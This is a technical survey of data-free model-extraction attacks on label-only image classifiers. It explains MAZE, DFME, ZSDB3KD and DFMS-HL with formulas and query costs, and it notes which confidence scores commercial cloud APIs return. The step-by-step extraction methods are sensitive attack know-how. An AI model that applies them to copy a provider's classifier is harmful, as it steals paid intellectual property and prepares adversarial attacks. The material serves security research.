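# Data-free model stealing when the victim returns only top-1 labels

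## What the attacker has and what a single label leaves out

In model stealing, or model extraction, an attacker copies a machine learning model by sending it inputs, recording the outputs and training a second model to reproduce them. Image classifiers, neural networks that assign a picture to one class from a fixed list, are a natural target because companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to them over the internet. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li et al., 2025) describes the usual arrangement, in which customers pay per query and see only inputs and outputs, not the architecture or parameters. The classifier under attack is called the *victim* and the attacker's copy is called the *clone*, though some papers use "student" or "substitute" for the copy.

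*High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two motives for cloning a model, theft and reconnaissance. A thief wants the victim's function without paying to develop it. The paper cites a Google model with 340 million parameters that took $61,000 worth of hardware per training run, and adds that searching for a good architecture and settings often costs more than the final training.

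Reconnaissance prepares for a further attack, usually with adversarial examples, which are images with small alterations that make a classifier give a wrong answer. The easiest way to find such an alteration is to compute the classifier's gradients, the derivatives that show how its output changes as each pixel changes. The victim's owner keeps its gradients private, but the attacker can compute the clone's, use them to build adversarial examples, and send these to the victim, where many of them also work. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026) lists recovering training data as another possible step after extraction.

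### Attacks without the training data

Jagielski and colleagues gave their attacker real photographs. They used part of a public set of 1.3 million images to query a victim trained on a billion proprietary ones. They considered this kind of extraction hard without natural images, and left removing that requirement to future work. *Data-free* attacks try to remove it. *Exploring Query Efficient Data Generation towards Data-free Model Stealing* (Pei, Lyu and colleagues, 2024) defines the setting this way: the attacker has no access to the victim's structure, parameters or training data, and sees only its predictions on generated samples.

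Authors disagree about what "data-free" rules out. Everyone excludes the victim's own training images, but *Towards Data-Free Model Stealing in a Hard Label Setting* (Sanyal, Addepalli and Babu, 2022) allows unrelated public images, which it calls proxy data. It also tests a stricter version that uses pictures of random shapes drawn by a program. One table in the paper lists Knockoff Nets, an earlier attack that queries the victim with images from other sources, among the methods that need data, while another marks it as data-free. An attack labeled "data-free" may therefore use tens of thousands of real photographs or none.

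### The attack loop

An attacker with no suitable images has to make them. The usual tool is a *generator*, a neural network that turns a vector of random numbers into an image. Sanyal and colleagues write out their attack as an algorithm, and its core is a loop that, with changes to one step or another, underlies most data-free attacks:

1. Draw a batch of random vectors $z$ from a standard normal distribution and pass them through the generator $G$, which gives images $x = G(z)$.
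2. Send the images to the victim $V$ and record the winning class for each, $\hat{y}(x) = \arg\max_i V_i(x)$.
3. Train the clone $C$ for one step on these pairs of images and labels.
4. Adjust the generator so that its next batch will be more useful to the clone.
5. Repeat until the *query budget*, the number of images the attacker may send, runs out.

Step 3 is ordinary supervised learning, with the victim in the place of a human labeller. The standard loss is cross-entropy,

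$$H(y, p) = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} y_k \log p_k,$$

where $K$ is the number of classes, $p$ holds the clone's probabilities and $y$ is the target. If the victim returns only a class name, $y$ is a one-hot vector: 1 for that class and 0 for all the others. The sum then shrinks to a single term, $-\log p_{\hat{y}}$. A clone that gives the victim's class a probability of 0.2 incurs a loss of 1.61, and one that gives it 0.9 incurs a loss of 0.11.

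Step 4 is harder. To learn which images would be most useful, the attacker would ideally follow the victim's gradients back through the image and into the generator, but the victim doesn't provide them. Some attacks estimate those gradients with extra queries. Sanyal and colleagues use the clone's gradients instead, reasoning that the clone becomes a better stand-in for the victim as training goes on. Early in training, however, the clone has learned almost nothing, so its gradients guide the generator poorly.

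### Soft and hard labels

A *soft label* gives a probability for every class, and a *hard label* names only the most probable (top-1) class. Suppose an attacker sends a ten-class victim a blurry picture of a cat, then changes a few pixels and sends it again. The numbers below are invented but plausible.

| Class | Soft label, first image | Soft label, altered image | Hard label, both images |
|---|---|---|---|
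| cat | 0.48 | 0.45 | 1 |
| dog | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0 |
| deer | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0 |
| horse | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0 |
| frog | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0 |
| bird | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 |
| the other four together | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 |

The soft label shows the attacker that the victim gives "dog" a much higher probability than "bird". The hard label omits this ranking of the losing classes. It also omits the margin, so the attacker sees only "cat" whether cat beats dog by 0.07, as it did here, or has a probability of 0.99. Nor can the attacker tell that the alteration cut the margin from 0.07 to 0.01 and brought the picture close to the victim's decision boundary, the line in the space of images where the winning class changes.

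Losing that last signal hurts step 4 the most. As a function of the image, a hard label is constant except at class boundaries, where it jumps. Its slope is zero everywhere else, so it gives the attacker no direction to follow.

Hard labels also distort step 3. With cross-entropy, the gradient on the clone's raw score for class $k$ is the clone's probability minus the label's, $p_k - y_k$. Suppose the clone already matches the victim perfectly on the first cat picture. The soft label would give a gradient of zero and leave the clone unchanged, but the hard label gives $0.48 - 1 = -0.52$ for cat and $+0.41$ for dog. The next step therefore moves the clone away from the victim's output and makes it too confident in cat. The attacker can average this out only by labelling many similar images, some of which fall on the dog side of the boundary.

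*Black-Box Dissector* (2021), an earlier attack, reports that existing methods suffered "catastrophic performance degradation" when they moved from full probabilities to hard labels. It attributes this to both the missing information and overfitting to the one-hot targets. One of its modules erases parts of an image to get more information from the victim's hard labels, and the other uses the clone's own soft labels to limit the overfitting.

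One hard label from a ten-class victim carries at most $\log_2 10 \approx 3.3$ bits of information, and one from a hundred-class victim at most 6.6 bits. The corresponding soft labels contain 9 and 99 independent numbers. These rough counts suggest that the disadvantage of seeing only hard labels grows with the number of classes. They don't translate directly into the number of extra queries an attacker needs, because much of the detail in soft labels may be of little use to a clone.

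### Accuracy and agreement

Researchers judge a finished clone in two ways. *Accuracy* is the share of real test images that the clone classifies correctly. *Agreement*, which Jagielski and colleagues treat as a form of "fidelity", is the share of test images on which clone and victim give the same label:

$$\text{accuracy} = \Pr[\hat{C}(x) = y], \qquad \text{agreement} = \Pr[\hat{C}(x) = \hat{V}(x)],$$

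where $y$ is now the true class and the hats mark each model's top-1 choice. If the victim mistakes a frog for a bird and the clone does the same, the image lowers the clone's accuracy and raises its agreement.

If a victim gets 90 of 100 test images right, a clone that makes exactly the same ten mistakes has 90% accuracy and 100% agreement with the victim. A second clone that fails on ten different images also has 90% accuracy, but it differs from the victim on twenty images, so its agreement is 80%. A third clone that made no mistakes would agree with the victim on only 90% of the images.

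The victim's and clone's accuracies only loosely determine how often the two models agree. If the victim is 95% accurate and the clone 85%, they can agree on anywhere from 80% to 90% of inputs. An attacker who wants a working classifier cares mainly about accuracy. Agreement matters more to an attacker who wants to make adversarial examples, because more of them transfer to the victim when the clone shares the victim's errors. Jagielski and colleagues point out that this attacker would want agreement on slightly altered images, which a score on ordinary test images does not measure.

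An attacker cannot recover the victim's exact weights from its outputs, because different weights can produce the same function. In a network with the common ReLU activation, for example, multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number changes nothing. Matching the victim on every input is possible in principle but can take an impractical number of queries. Jagielski and colleagues construct two-layer networks of width $3k$ that take on the order of $p^k$ queries to extract, where $p$ is the number of values a pixel can take. At 256 values and a width of only 30, that is about $10^{24}$ queries, even for an attacker who sees the network's raw scores. This is a worst case, and real classifiers are not built to hide their behaviour in a tiny fraction of possible inputs. Still, perfect agreement has proved hard to reach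 even on natural images. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) cites an experiment in which agreement peaked at 93.4%, although the attacker had all of the victim's training data and its training settings.

### The test datasets

Nearly all the evidence on label-only, data-free theft comes from victims that researchers trained themselves on a few public datasets:

| Dataset | Content | Classes | Image size in pixels | Accuracy of random guessing |
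|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | handwritten digits | 10 | 28 × 28, greyscale | 10% |
| SVHN | digits from photographs of house numbers | 10 | 32 × 32, colour | 10% |
| CIFAR-10 | animals and vehicles | 10 | 32 × 32, colour | 10% |
| CIFAR-100 | animals, plants, objects, scenes | 100 | 32 × 32, colour | 1% |
| Tiny ImageNet | a wide range of objects and animals | 200 | 64 × 64, colour | 0.5% |

These datasets vary greatly in difficulty. An MNIST image has 784 numbers, and crude strokes on a plain background already resemble real digits, so a generator can find useful queries by chance. A CIFAR image has 3,072 numbers and a Tiny ImageNet image has 12,288. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images are the same size, but CIFAR-100 has ten times as many classes, so comparing the two is the cleanest test of how the number of classes affects an attack. Images in all five datasets are much smaller than the photographs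 customers send to a commercial service.

### What commercial services return

Sanyal and colleagues justify the hard-label setting by claiming that "most of the APIs allow access to only the top-1 labels". (An API is the interface through which a customer's program queries a service.) The current documentation of the three big cloud providers does not support this claim.

Amazon's general image service, Rekognition, returns a list of labels, each with a confidence score. In an example from AWS's *DetectLabels*, the labels for a seaside picture are lighthouse at 98.4629, rock at 79.2097 and sea at 75.061. The service leaves out labels below 55% by default, but the caller can change that threshold. For classifiers that customers train on their own images, callers can get every label by setting the minimum confidence to 0, according to AWS's *Analyzing an image with a trained model*.

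Microsoft's Custom Vision, another service for training one's own classifier, is similar. The sample program in Microsoft's *Create an image classification project with the Custom Vision SDK* prints a probability for each tag: 93.53% for hemlock and 0.01% for Japanese cherry in one version. Microsoft plans to retire the service and will support existing customers until 25 September 2028, according to Microsoft's *What is Custom Vision?*

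Google's AutoML, which trains classifiers on a customer's images, comes closest to the top-1 assumption. According to Google Cloud's *Interpret prediction results from image classification models*, a single-label classifier returns one category and its confidence score. That is still more information than a hard label, because the score would fall as an altered image approached a decision boundary. In batch mode, the output lists all the categories with their scores. According to Google Cloud's documentation, its ready-made Vision service returns ten results by default and gives each label a score between 0 and 1.

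Not all of these scores are strictly soft labels. Amazon's three scores for the seaside picture add up to about 253, because the service rates each label separately instead of dividing a single total among them. But the scores still give an attacker much of what a hard label leaves out, including a ranking and a number that can change when the image changes slightly. An attacker with direct access to any of these services would have no reason to discard them.

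The hard-label setting makes more sense as a worst case. A developer may build an app on top of a classifier and show users only the name of the winning class. An attacker who uses the app then gets a hard label, whatever the underlying service returns. Providers can also distort the probabilities on purpose. Sanyal and colleagues cite defences that do this but leave the top-1 class unchanged, so that honest customers still get the right answer. Such a defence does nothing against an attack that uses only the label. To stop that attack by changing the classifier's outputs, a provider would have to return some wrong labels, which paying customers might also receive.

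## The first attacks: estimating gradients and measuring distances to the boundary

*Dual Student Networks for Data-Free Model Stealing* (2023) names two attacks, MAZE and DFME, as the first solutions to data-free model extraction. Both date from 2020 and need soft labels. They estimate the victim's gradients from small changes in its probabilities, which doesn't work if the victim returns only a class name. ZSDB3KD, published a year later, needs only labels, but it takes billions of queries to copy a ten-class victim.

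### A game between generator and clone

Kariyappa, Prakash and Qureshi (2020), in *MAZE*, set up the attack as a game. The attacker trains the generator to produce images on which clone and victim differ, and trains the clone to remove the difference. They measured the difference with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} V_k(x) \log \frac{V_k(x)}{C_k(x)},$$

where $V_k(x)$ and $C_k(x)$ are the probabilities that victim and clone give to class $k$. The divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. The whole game is then

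$$\min_{C} \max_{G} \; \mathbb{E}_{z}\left[\mathcal{L}(G(z))\right].$$

Once the clone matches the victim on one kind of image, $\mathcal{L}$ is close to zero for those images. Training then pushes the generator towards images the clone still gets wrong, whether or not they look natural.

Because the generator keeps changing, the clone can forget what it learned from earlier batches. MAZE therefore stores past images with the victim's outputs and retrains the clone on them without new queries. This replay memory raised the clone's accuracy by 7.3% on average over four datasets.

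### Estimating the victim's gradient

To train the generator on $\mathcal{L}$, the attacker needs the victim's gradients, which are private. The chain rule separates the private part from the rest:

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \theta_G} = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial x} \cdot \frac{\partial x}{\partial \theta_G},$$

where $\theta_G$ stands for the generator's weights. The attacker owns the generator and can compute the second factor exactly, so only the first needs estimating. This saves a great many queries, because the cost of an estimate grows with the number of quantities involved. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, while a generator can have millions of weights.

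Both attacks estimate the first factor with *forward differences*. The attacker nudges the image in a random direction, queries the victim again and sees how much $\mathcal{L}$ has changed:

$$\hat{\nabla}_x \mathcal{L}(x) = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} d \cdot \frac{\mathcal{L}(x + \epsilon u_i) - \mathcal{L}(x)}{\epsilon} \, u_i .$$

Here each $u_i$ is a random direction of length 1, $\epsilon$ is the size of the nudge (0.001 in both attacks), $m$ is the number of directions and $d$ is the number of values in the image. The fraction is the slope of $\mathcal{L}$ along $u_i$. A single random direction captures only a small part of the full gradient, and the factor $d$ makes up for this on average.

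Estimating the gradient for one generated image takes $m + 1$ queries, one for the image itself and one for each of its $m$ nudged copies. MAZE uses ten directions ($m = 10$) and batches of 128 images. In each round it trains the generator on one batch, which takes $128 \times 11 = 1{,}408$ queries, and the clone on five batches, which take 640. Training the generator therefore uses more than two thirds of the query budget.

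Truong, Walls and colleagues (2020) reversed that ratio in *Data-Free Model Extraction* (DFME) by using a single direction. With $m = 1$, 71% of the queries train the clone. The gradient estimate is very poor, since a random direction in 3,072 dimensions is almost perpendicular to the true gradient. But the attacker can still tell from the slope whether to move forwards or backwards along that direction, which was enough to train the clone. When Truong and colleagues flipped the direction at random half the time, the clone never got above 20% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

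They also replaced the KL divergence. As the clone approaches the victim, the gradient of the KL divergence shrinks towards zero, which leaves the generator with little to follow. DFME instead adds up the absolute differences between the two models' *logits*, the raw scores that a network turns into probabilities:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\ell_1}(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} |v_k - c_k|, \qquad v_k \approx \log V_k(x) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} \log V_j(x).$$

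The second formula recovers the victim's logits $v_k$ from its probabilities. Taking logarithms gives the logits up to an unknown constant, and subtracting the mean removes that constant because the true logits of trained networks average almost exactly zero. On CIFAR-10, the clone reached 88.1% with this loss, 76.7% with the KL divergence and 73.2% with logarithms but no mean subtraction.

### Results with soft labels

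In the comparison by Sanyal and colleagues, DFME reaches 88.10% on CIFAR-10 and MAZE 45.60%, against a victim with 95.5% accuracy and with about 20 million queries each. The MAZE figure is disputed. It comes from Truong and colleagues, who tried to reproduce the attack from its description after its inventors declined to share their code. The inventors' own result is almost twice as high:

| Attack | Who ran it | Queries | Victim's accuracy | Clone's accuracy |
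|---|---|---|---|---|
| DFME | Truong and colleagues | 20 million | 95.5% | 88.1% |
| MAZE | Truong and colleagues | 20 million | 95.5% | 45.6% |
| MAZE | Kariyappa and colleagues | 30 million | 92.26% | 89.85% |

The larger budget is unlikely to explain a gap of 44 points. The two groups also used different network architectures, and the reproduction may have failed more because of missing details than because of the method. Truong and colleagues warn that extraction can be sensitive to its settings, and their budgets leave out the queries an attacker would use to tune those settings. The low number is therefore weak evidence that MAZE itself performs badly.

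The groups also disagree about how accurate the gradient estimate has to be. Kariyappa and colleagues found that estimating it from fewer than ten directions lowered the clone's accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 20 million queries. DFME reached 85% accuracy with about 10 million queries using one direction, but needed 20 million using ten. The different loss functions may explain the disagreement.

In both sets of experiments, however, the generator was essential on CIFAR-10. Clones trained on the victim's answers to pure noise stayed at 10% accuracy, the level of random guessing. On SVHN, which is much easier, Truong and colleagues trained a clone to 84.1% accuracy using noise alone. DFME raised this to 95.2% with 2 million queries, one percentage point below the victim.

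### Why hard labels defeat the estimate

Suppose a victim that knows only cats and dogs gives a generated image a probability of 0.62 for cat, and the clone gives it 0.55. To keep the arithmetic short, let the disagreement be the difference between these two numbers, 0.07. The attacker nudges the image by $\epsilon = 0.001$ in a random direction $u$, and the victim's probability for cat rises to 0.63. (A real nudge of this size would usually have a smaller effect.) If the clone's output stays the same, the disagreement is now 0.08 and the slope is

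$$\frac{0.08 - 0.07}{0.001} = 10.$$

The slope is positive, so the generator should shift its images towards $u$. If the probability had fallen to 0.61, the slope would have been $-10$ and the generator should have shifted them away from $u$.

A label-only victim answers "cat" both times. The attacker has to treat this as a probability of 1, so the disagreement is 0.45 before the nudge and 0.45 after it:

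$$\frac{0.45 - 0.45}{0.001} = 0.$$

Any other direction gives the same result unless the nudge carries the image across the decision boundary. Averaging over more directions that don't cross it still gives zero. In the rare case that a nudge does cross, the victim's value for cat drops from 1 to 0, the disagreement jumps to 0.55 and the estimated slope is 100. That number depends on the size of the nudge, not on how steeply the victim's probabilities change.

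In a real attack, each nudge also changes the clone's output slightly, so the measured slope is not exactly zero. But the attacker can compute the clone's contribution without any queries. The extra queries therefore add no information, and the attacker can't tell whether to step forwards or backwards along each nudge, which DFME depends on. DFME's loss also has a problem with hard labels, because a one-hot answer contains zeros and the logarithm of zero is undefined. *CaBaGe* (2024), a later attack, also notes that DFME performs worse when only hard labels are available.

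One solution, which Sanyal and colleagues later used, is to let the clone stand in for the victim when training the generator. *DaST* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2020) had already used a version of this idea in a label-only attack. Its generator has a separate branch for each class, and a term in the generator's loss rewards each branch for images that the clone puts in the intended class. The goal was to make adversarial examples, and these were less effective when the victim returned only labels. On MNIST, one standard method of making them fooled the victim 96.36% of the time when the clone had learned from the victim's probabilities, and 64.61% when it had learned from top-1 labels.

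### Rebuilding soft labels from distances

ZSDB3KD (Wang, 2021) instead uses queries to recover the soft labels themselves. Distillation means training a small "student" network on the outputs of a larger "teacher". In *Zero-Shot Knowledge Distillation from a Decision-Based Black-Box Model*, Wang presents the work as the first to do this with a teacher that returns only classes. DaST's label-only version is older, but ZSDB3KD became the baseline for later label-only attacks on CIFAR-10.

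The method rests on the idea that an image close to the boundary with another class probably has a high probability for that class. A cat picture that needs only a small change to become a dog should get a higher probability for dog than one that needs a large change. The attacker can measure such distances with labels alone. For an image $x_0$ that the victim calls a cat, the distance to "dog" takes four steps:

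1. Take any image that the victim calls a dog and draw a straight line from $x_0$ to it. Query the midpoint, keep the half of the line on which the label changes, and repeat until the remaining piece is tiny. Its position is a point $b$ on the boundary.
2. Send the victim 200 slightly altered copies of $b$, each moved in a random direction $u_q$. Record $s_q = +1$ if the answer is "dog" and $-1$ if it is anything else. The average $\frac{1}{200}\sum_q s_q u_q$ points roughly straight across the boundary, into the dog region.
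3. Move a short way in that direction, then search along the line back to $x_0$ for a new boundary point. It is usually closer to $x_0$ than $b$ was.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the distance stops shrinking or the query limit runs out. The final distance is $r_{\text{dog}}$.

Step 2 again estimates a gradient from small nudges. This works here because the nudges start on the boundary, where about half of them change the label, rather than at an arbitrary image, where almost none do.

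The attacker measures the distance $r_n$ to every class $n$ other than the victim's answer $m$, and turns the distances into logits:

$$S = \sum_{n \neq m} \frac{1}{r_n}, \qquad a_n = \frac{1/r_n}{S^2} \;\; (n \neq m), \qquad a_m = \frac{S}{S^2} = \frac{1}{S}.$$

The predicted class always gets the largest logit, and nearer classes get larger logits than distant ones. Dividing by $S^2$ makes the label more confident when all the boundaries are far away. Wang then divides the logits by 0.3 and converts them into probabilities with softmax.

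If a victim has three classes and a cat picture is at distance 1 from "dog" and 4 from "bird", then $S = 1.25$, the logits are 0.80, 0.64 and 0.16, and the soft label is 0.59 for cat, 0.34 for dog and 0.07 for bird. If both distances double, the soft label becomes 0.74, 0.25 and 0.01.

The rebuilt soft labels are not the victim's actual probabilities, and the formula doesn't guarantee that they are close. Wang tested whether they are good enough by applying them to real CIFAR-10 training images, with an AlexNet victim and a clone that had half as many filters per layer. The clone reached 78.30% accuracy with the rebuilt labels, 77.81% with the victim's true soft labels, and 77.28% with the dataset's own hard labels. Soft labels built from random distances gave 77.04%. So the rebuilt labels work, but with real images, replacing the measured distances with random ones lowered accuracy by little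 more than a point. The choice of images mattered far more, since with random noise as the queries, the clone reached only 14.79% with true soft labels and 13.53% with hard ones.

### Making the images

Wang had no generator to train, so ZSDB3KD makes its images one at a time, using the same boundary searches. The premise is that a trained classifier separates its training images well, so these lie further from its boundaries than noise does. An image that moves away from the boundaries should therefore become more like the training data. For each image, the attacker:

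1. starts from random noise that the victim assigns to the desired class;
2. finds the nearest boundary point with any other class, using the search described above;
3. estimates the direction across the boundary at that point;
4. moves the image the opposite way, deeper into its own class, and returns to step 2.

Wang repeated the cycle 40 times per image on MNIST and 100 times on CIFAR-10, and made 8,000 images per class. On MNIST, recognisable digits emerged from the noise, and the clone reached 96.54% accuracy, compared with the victim's 99.33%.

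CIFAR-10 was much harder. The AlexNet clone reached 59.46% against a victim with 79.30%, almost 19 points lower than when the same rebuilt labels were used with real images. Without data augmentation, which adds cropped, flipped and rotated copies of the images to the training set, the clone reached only 37.58%. Sanyal and colleagues list 50.18% for ZSDB3KD against a ResNet-18 victim with 93.65% accuracy. This clone was less accurate than the augmented AlexNet clone even though its victim was more accurate, which suggests that the images transfer poorly to deeper networks.

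### Where the queries go

Sanyal and colleagues put the cost of ZSDB3KD at 4,000 million queries but don't break the number down. Mukherjee, Pulikunnel and colleagues (2026), in *ZOPGA-KD*, supply a formula:

$$\text{queries} = N \times (I + K - 1) \times B,$$

where $N$ is the number of images, $I$ the number of cycles used to make each one, $K$ the number of classes and $B$ the query limit for one boundary search. Wang's settings for CIFAR-10 were $I = 100$, $K = 10$ and $B = 5{,}000$, which gives the following cost for a single image:

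| Purpose | Boundary searches | Queries | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving the image away from the boundary | 100 | 500,000 | 92% |
| Measuring distances to the nine other classes | 9 | 45,000 | 8% |
| Total | 109 | 545,000 | 100% |

Wang made 8,000 images for each of the ten classes, and Mukherjee and colleagues give $N$ as 80,000. With that value, their formula yields 43.6 billion queries for CIFAR-10. They list only 4.4 billion, which matches the 4.36 billion that the formula yields for 8,000 images. Their MNIST total of 2 billion is also too low by a factor of ten. The figure of 4 billion that later papers repeat therefore seems to cover only one of the ten classes.

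The true total could be somewhat lower than 43.6 billion, because 5,000 is a limit and some searches may stop early. It could also be higher, because the formula leaves out the queries needed to find starting noise for every class and the extra searches for augmented copies whose label has changed.

Wang found that the labels could be made with far fewer queries, since about 100 per boundary search already gave satisfactory clones with real images. This would save at most 8% of the total, however, because nearly all the queries go into making the images. The total also rises steeply with the number of classes, because each new class needs its own images and adds one more distance to measure for every image. With Wang's settings, a victim with 100 classes would take 800,000 images and about 800 billion queries.

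Mukherjee and colleagues' own attack gives a rough idea of how much of ZSDB3KD's query count is due to the missing probabilities. Like ZSDB3KD, it starts from simple random patterns and improves each image separately, but it has the victim's scores, so it can use forward differences to raise the probability of the desired class directly. Against an AlexNet victim with 84.95% accuracy on CIFAR-10, it made 40,000 images with 192 million queries, or about 4,800 per image, roughly a hundredth of what ZSDB3KD needs. The clone reached 78.41% accuracy. Mukherjee and colleagues leave a hard-label version to future work.

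## DFMS-HL: unrelated images and a class-diversity loss

ZSDB3KD uses most of its queries to make images one at a time. DFMS-HL, Sanyal and colleagues' hard-label attack, returns to using a generator, but first trains it on images that can be unrelated to the victim's task. It copies a CIFAR-10 victim with about 8 million queries, 500 times fewer than the figure usually quoted for ZSDB3KD, and its clones are much more accurate than ZSDB3KD's.

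DFMS-HL takes two of its main parts from *DeGAN* (Addepalli, Nayak and colleagues, 2019), a distillation method for compressing or updating a classifier without its original training data. *DeGAN* uses other images in place of that data and adds a loss that spreads generated images over the classifier's classes. It assumes access to the classifier itself, including its gradients. DFMS-HL adapts both ideas to a victim that returns only class names.

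### Starting from proxy data

The term *proxy data* comes from Addepalli and colleagues, who used it to cover public datasets, pictures from the web and synthetic images. They reasoned that pictures from related domains share low-level statistics, such as how the colours of neighbouring pixels relate. A generator that has learned these statistics starts much closer to real photographs than one that starts from noise. Researchers call this head start an *image prior*.

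DFMS-HL teaches the generator this prior with a generative adversarial network (GAN), which adds a second network, the *discriminator* $D$. The discriminator looks at an image and estimates the probability that it came from the proxy set and not from the generator. The two networks train against each other:

$$\min_{G}\max_{D}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{proxy}}\left[\log D(x)\right] + \mathbb{E}_{z}\left[\log\left(1 - D(G(z))\right)\right].$$

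If the discriminator gives a generated image a probability of 0.2, the second term is $\log 0.8 = -0.22$. If the generator improves the image until the discriminator gives it 0.7, the term falls to $\log 0.3 = -1.20$. The attacker can train the GAN for as long as necessary because this training requires no queries to the victim.

The whole attack has five stages:

1. Train the GAN on the proxy images alone.
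2. Send the victim a mix of proxy images and GAN images, and train a first clone on the answers. This takes 50,000 queries.
3. Freeze the first clone and tune the generator with two losses: the adversarial loss above, which keeps its images close to the proxies, and a class-diversity loss, which uses the clone's predictions to spread them over the classes.
4. Train a new clone from scratch on images from the tuned generator, with another 50,000 queries.
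5. Alternate. Update the generator and discriminator once with the clone frozen, then update the clone once on freshly labelled images, and continue until the query budget runs out.

In the last stage, each pass uses one query per proxy image. With 50,000 drawn pictures as the proxy set, 150 passes take 7.5 million queries, and the two initial clones bring the total to 7.6 million. The published pseudocode has a sign error, in that the discriminator minimises the sum that it should maximise according to the formula above.

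In *Efficient Data-Free Model Stealing with Label Diversity*, Liu, Wen and colleagues (2024) removed the early stages from the soft-label version of the attack and went straight to alternating. The clone's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 89.6% to 84.9%.

### The clone's gradients in place of the victim's

DFMS-HL never estimates the victim's gradients. The generator's losses depend on the discriminator and the clone, and the attacker owns both, so backpropagation gives exact gradients. *Dual Student Networks for Data-Free Model Stealing* explains that keeping the generator's images close to the synthetic images and balancing the classes removes the need for the gradient estimates that DFME relies on. All the queries can then go to training the clone, compared with 71% in DFME.

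Sanyal and colleagues describe the clone's gradients as a proxy for the victim's, but DFMS-HL uses the clone only to estimate an image's likely class and how to change the image to move it into a class that the batch lacks. Unlike MAZE and DFME, it has no loss that rewards images on which the victim and clone differ.

The clone will sometimes be wrong about this, and may push the generator towards images that it classifies as deer but the victim classifies as horses. In the next clone update, the victim labels those images "horse", which corrects the clone's mistake on them. The weakness is that the generator can keep making images that the clone already classifies correctly, and the attacker still pays for every label.

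### Class collapse

A prior makes images look more natural, but the victim may still assign most of them to a few classes. Liu and colleagues sent fixed sets of images to a CIFAR-10 victim with 93.0% accuracy and trained clones on its soft labels. They also measured the entropy of the victim's predictions for each set. With ten classes, this entropy ranges from 0, when all images fall into one class, to 2.30, when the classes are equally common.

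| Images sent to the victim | Entropy of its answers | Clone's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA (celebrity faces) | 1.05 | 18.4% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 1.10 | 36.9% |
| Random noise | 1.20 | 32.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.16 | 88.8% |
| CIFAR-10 itself | 2.30 | 92.5% |

Real photographs of faces did worse than noise. Their entropy of 1.05 is lower than it would be if the victim had divided them evenly among three classes. The table doesn't prove that diversity alone determines the result, because CIFAR-100 is also the set most like CIFAR-10, and Liu and colleagues note that DFME trains good clones with images of fairly low entropy. But images that the victim assigns to only a few classes are clearly a poor basis for a clone.

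Generators have the same problem, known as *class collapse*. Sanyal and colleagues trained a GAN on drawn shapes and counted how many of its images fell into each class. Very few fell into classes 1, 4 and 6, which are cars, deer and frogs in CIFAR-10's numbering.

Hard labels make this worse. If the victim never returns the label "deer", the clone has no examples of deer, and each update lowers its deer score because the label's value for deer is always zero. The clone then misclassifies almost every real deer. CIFAR-10's test set has equal numbers of each class, so each missing class lowers the clone's maximum accuracy by ten percentage points. With soft labels, the clone could still learn something about deer from the deer probabilities for images that the victim classifies as horses.

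### The class-diversity loss

DFMS-HL counters class collapse with a loss on the whole batch. The attacker passes the $N$ images of a batch through the clone, averages its probabilities for each class, and computes the negative entropy of these averages:

$$a_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \text{softmax}\left(C(x_i)\right)_j, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{div}} = \sum_{j=1}^{K} a_j \log a_j .$$

Here $C(x_i)$ stands for the clone's raw scores for image $x_i$, which softmax turns into probabilities. The generator minimises $\mathcal{L}_{\text{div}}$, so lower values are better. For a ten-class victim, some typical batches score as follows:

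| Batch, as the clone sees it | $\mathcal{L}_{\text{div}}$ |
|---|---|
| Every image certainly a cat | 0 |
| Half certainly cats, half certainly dogs | −0.69 |
| Half certainly cats, the rest spread evenly over the other nine classes | −1.79 |
| Nine classes equally common, no deer | −2.20 |
| Ten classes equally common | −2.30 |

The fourth and fifth rows differ by only 0.11, although the missing class would lower the clone's accuracy by up to ten points. Sanyal and colleagues multiply the class-diversity loss by 500 on CIFAR-10, which raises the difference to about 53. The adversarial loss is only −0.69 for an image to which the discriminator assigns a 50% probability of being real.

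The exact weight matters little. With photographs from ten CIFAR-100 classes as proxies, weights between 100 and 1,000 all gave clones between 69.13% and 69.66%. The formula suggests a reason. Let $p_{ij}$ be the clone's probability for class $j$ on image $i$, and $s_{ij}$ the raw score behind it. Then

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{div}}}{\partial s_{ij}} = \frac{p_{ij}}{N}\left(\log a_j - \sum_{k=1}^{K} p_{ik}\log a_k\right).$$

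When all classes are equally common, every $\log a_k$ is the same and the bracketed term is zero. This loss therefore gives no gradient to a generator that already makes balanced batches, however large the loss weight.

Unfortunately, the factor $p_{ij}$ in front also shrinks the gradient for classes to which the clone assigns little probability. Take an image that the clone classifies as a cat with near certainty, in a batch where cats make up 20%. If the clone's probability for deer is 0.05 both on this image and on average over the batch, the gradient on the deer score is $-0.066/N$. If both values are 0.001, it is only $-0.005/N$. The loss therefore pushes about twelve times harder towards an uncommon class than towards one that has almost disappeared, even though the second needs a larger push. It can balance classes that the clone still predicts, but it does little to restore one that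 the clone has stopped predicting. The first clone therefore needs labels from as many classes as possible.

### Why an unsure clone can satisfy the loss

The loss depends only on the clone's average class probabilities over a batch, so it can be low even when the victim assigns every image to the same class. For example, if the clone gives every class a probability of 0.1 on every image, then every $a_j$ is 0.1 and the loss is at its minimum, −2.30. The victim may still label all of these images as frogs, which would leave the batch with no diversity in the victim's labels.

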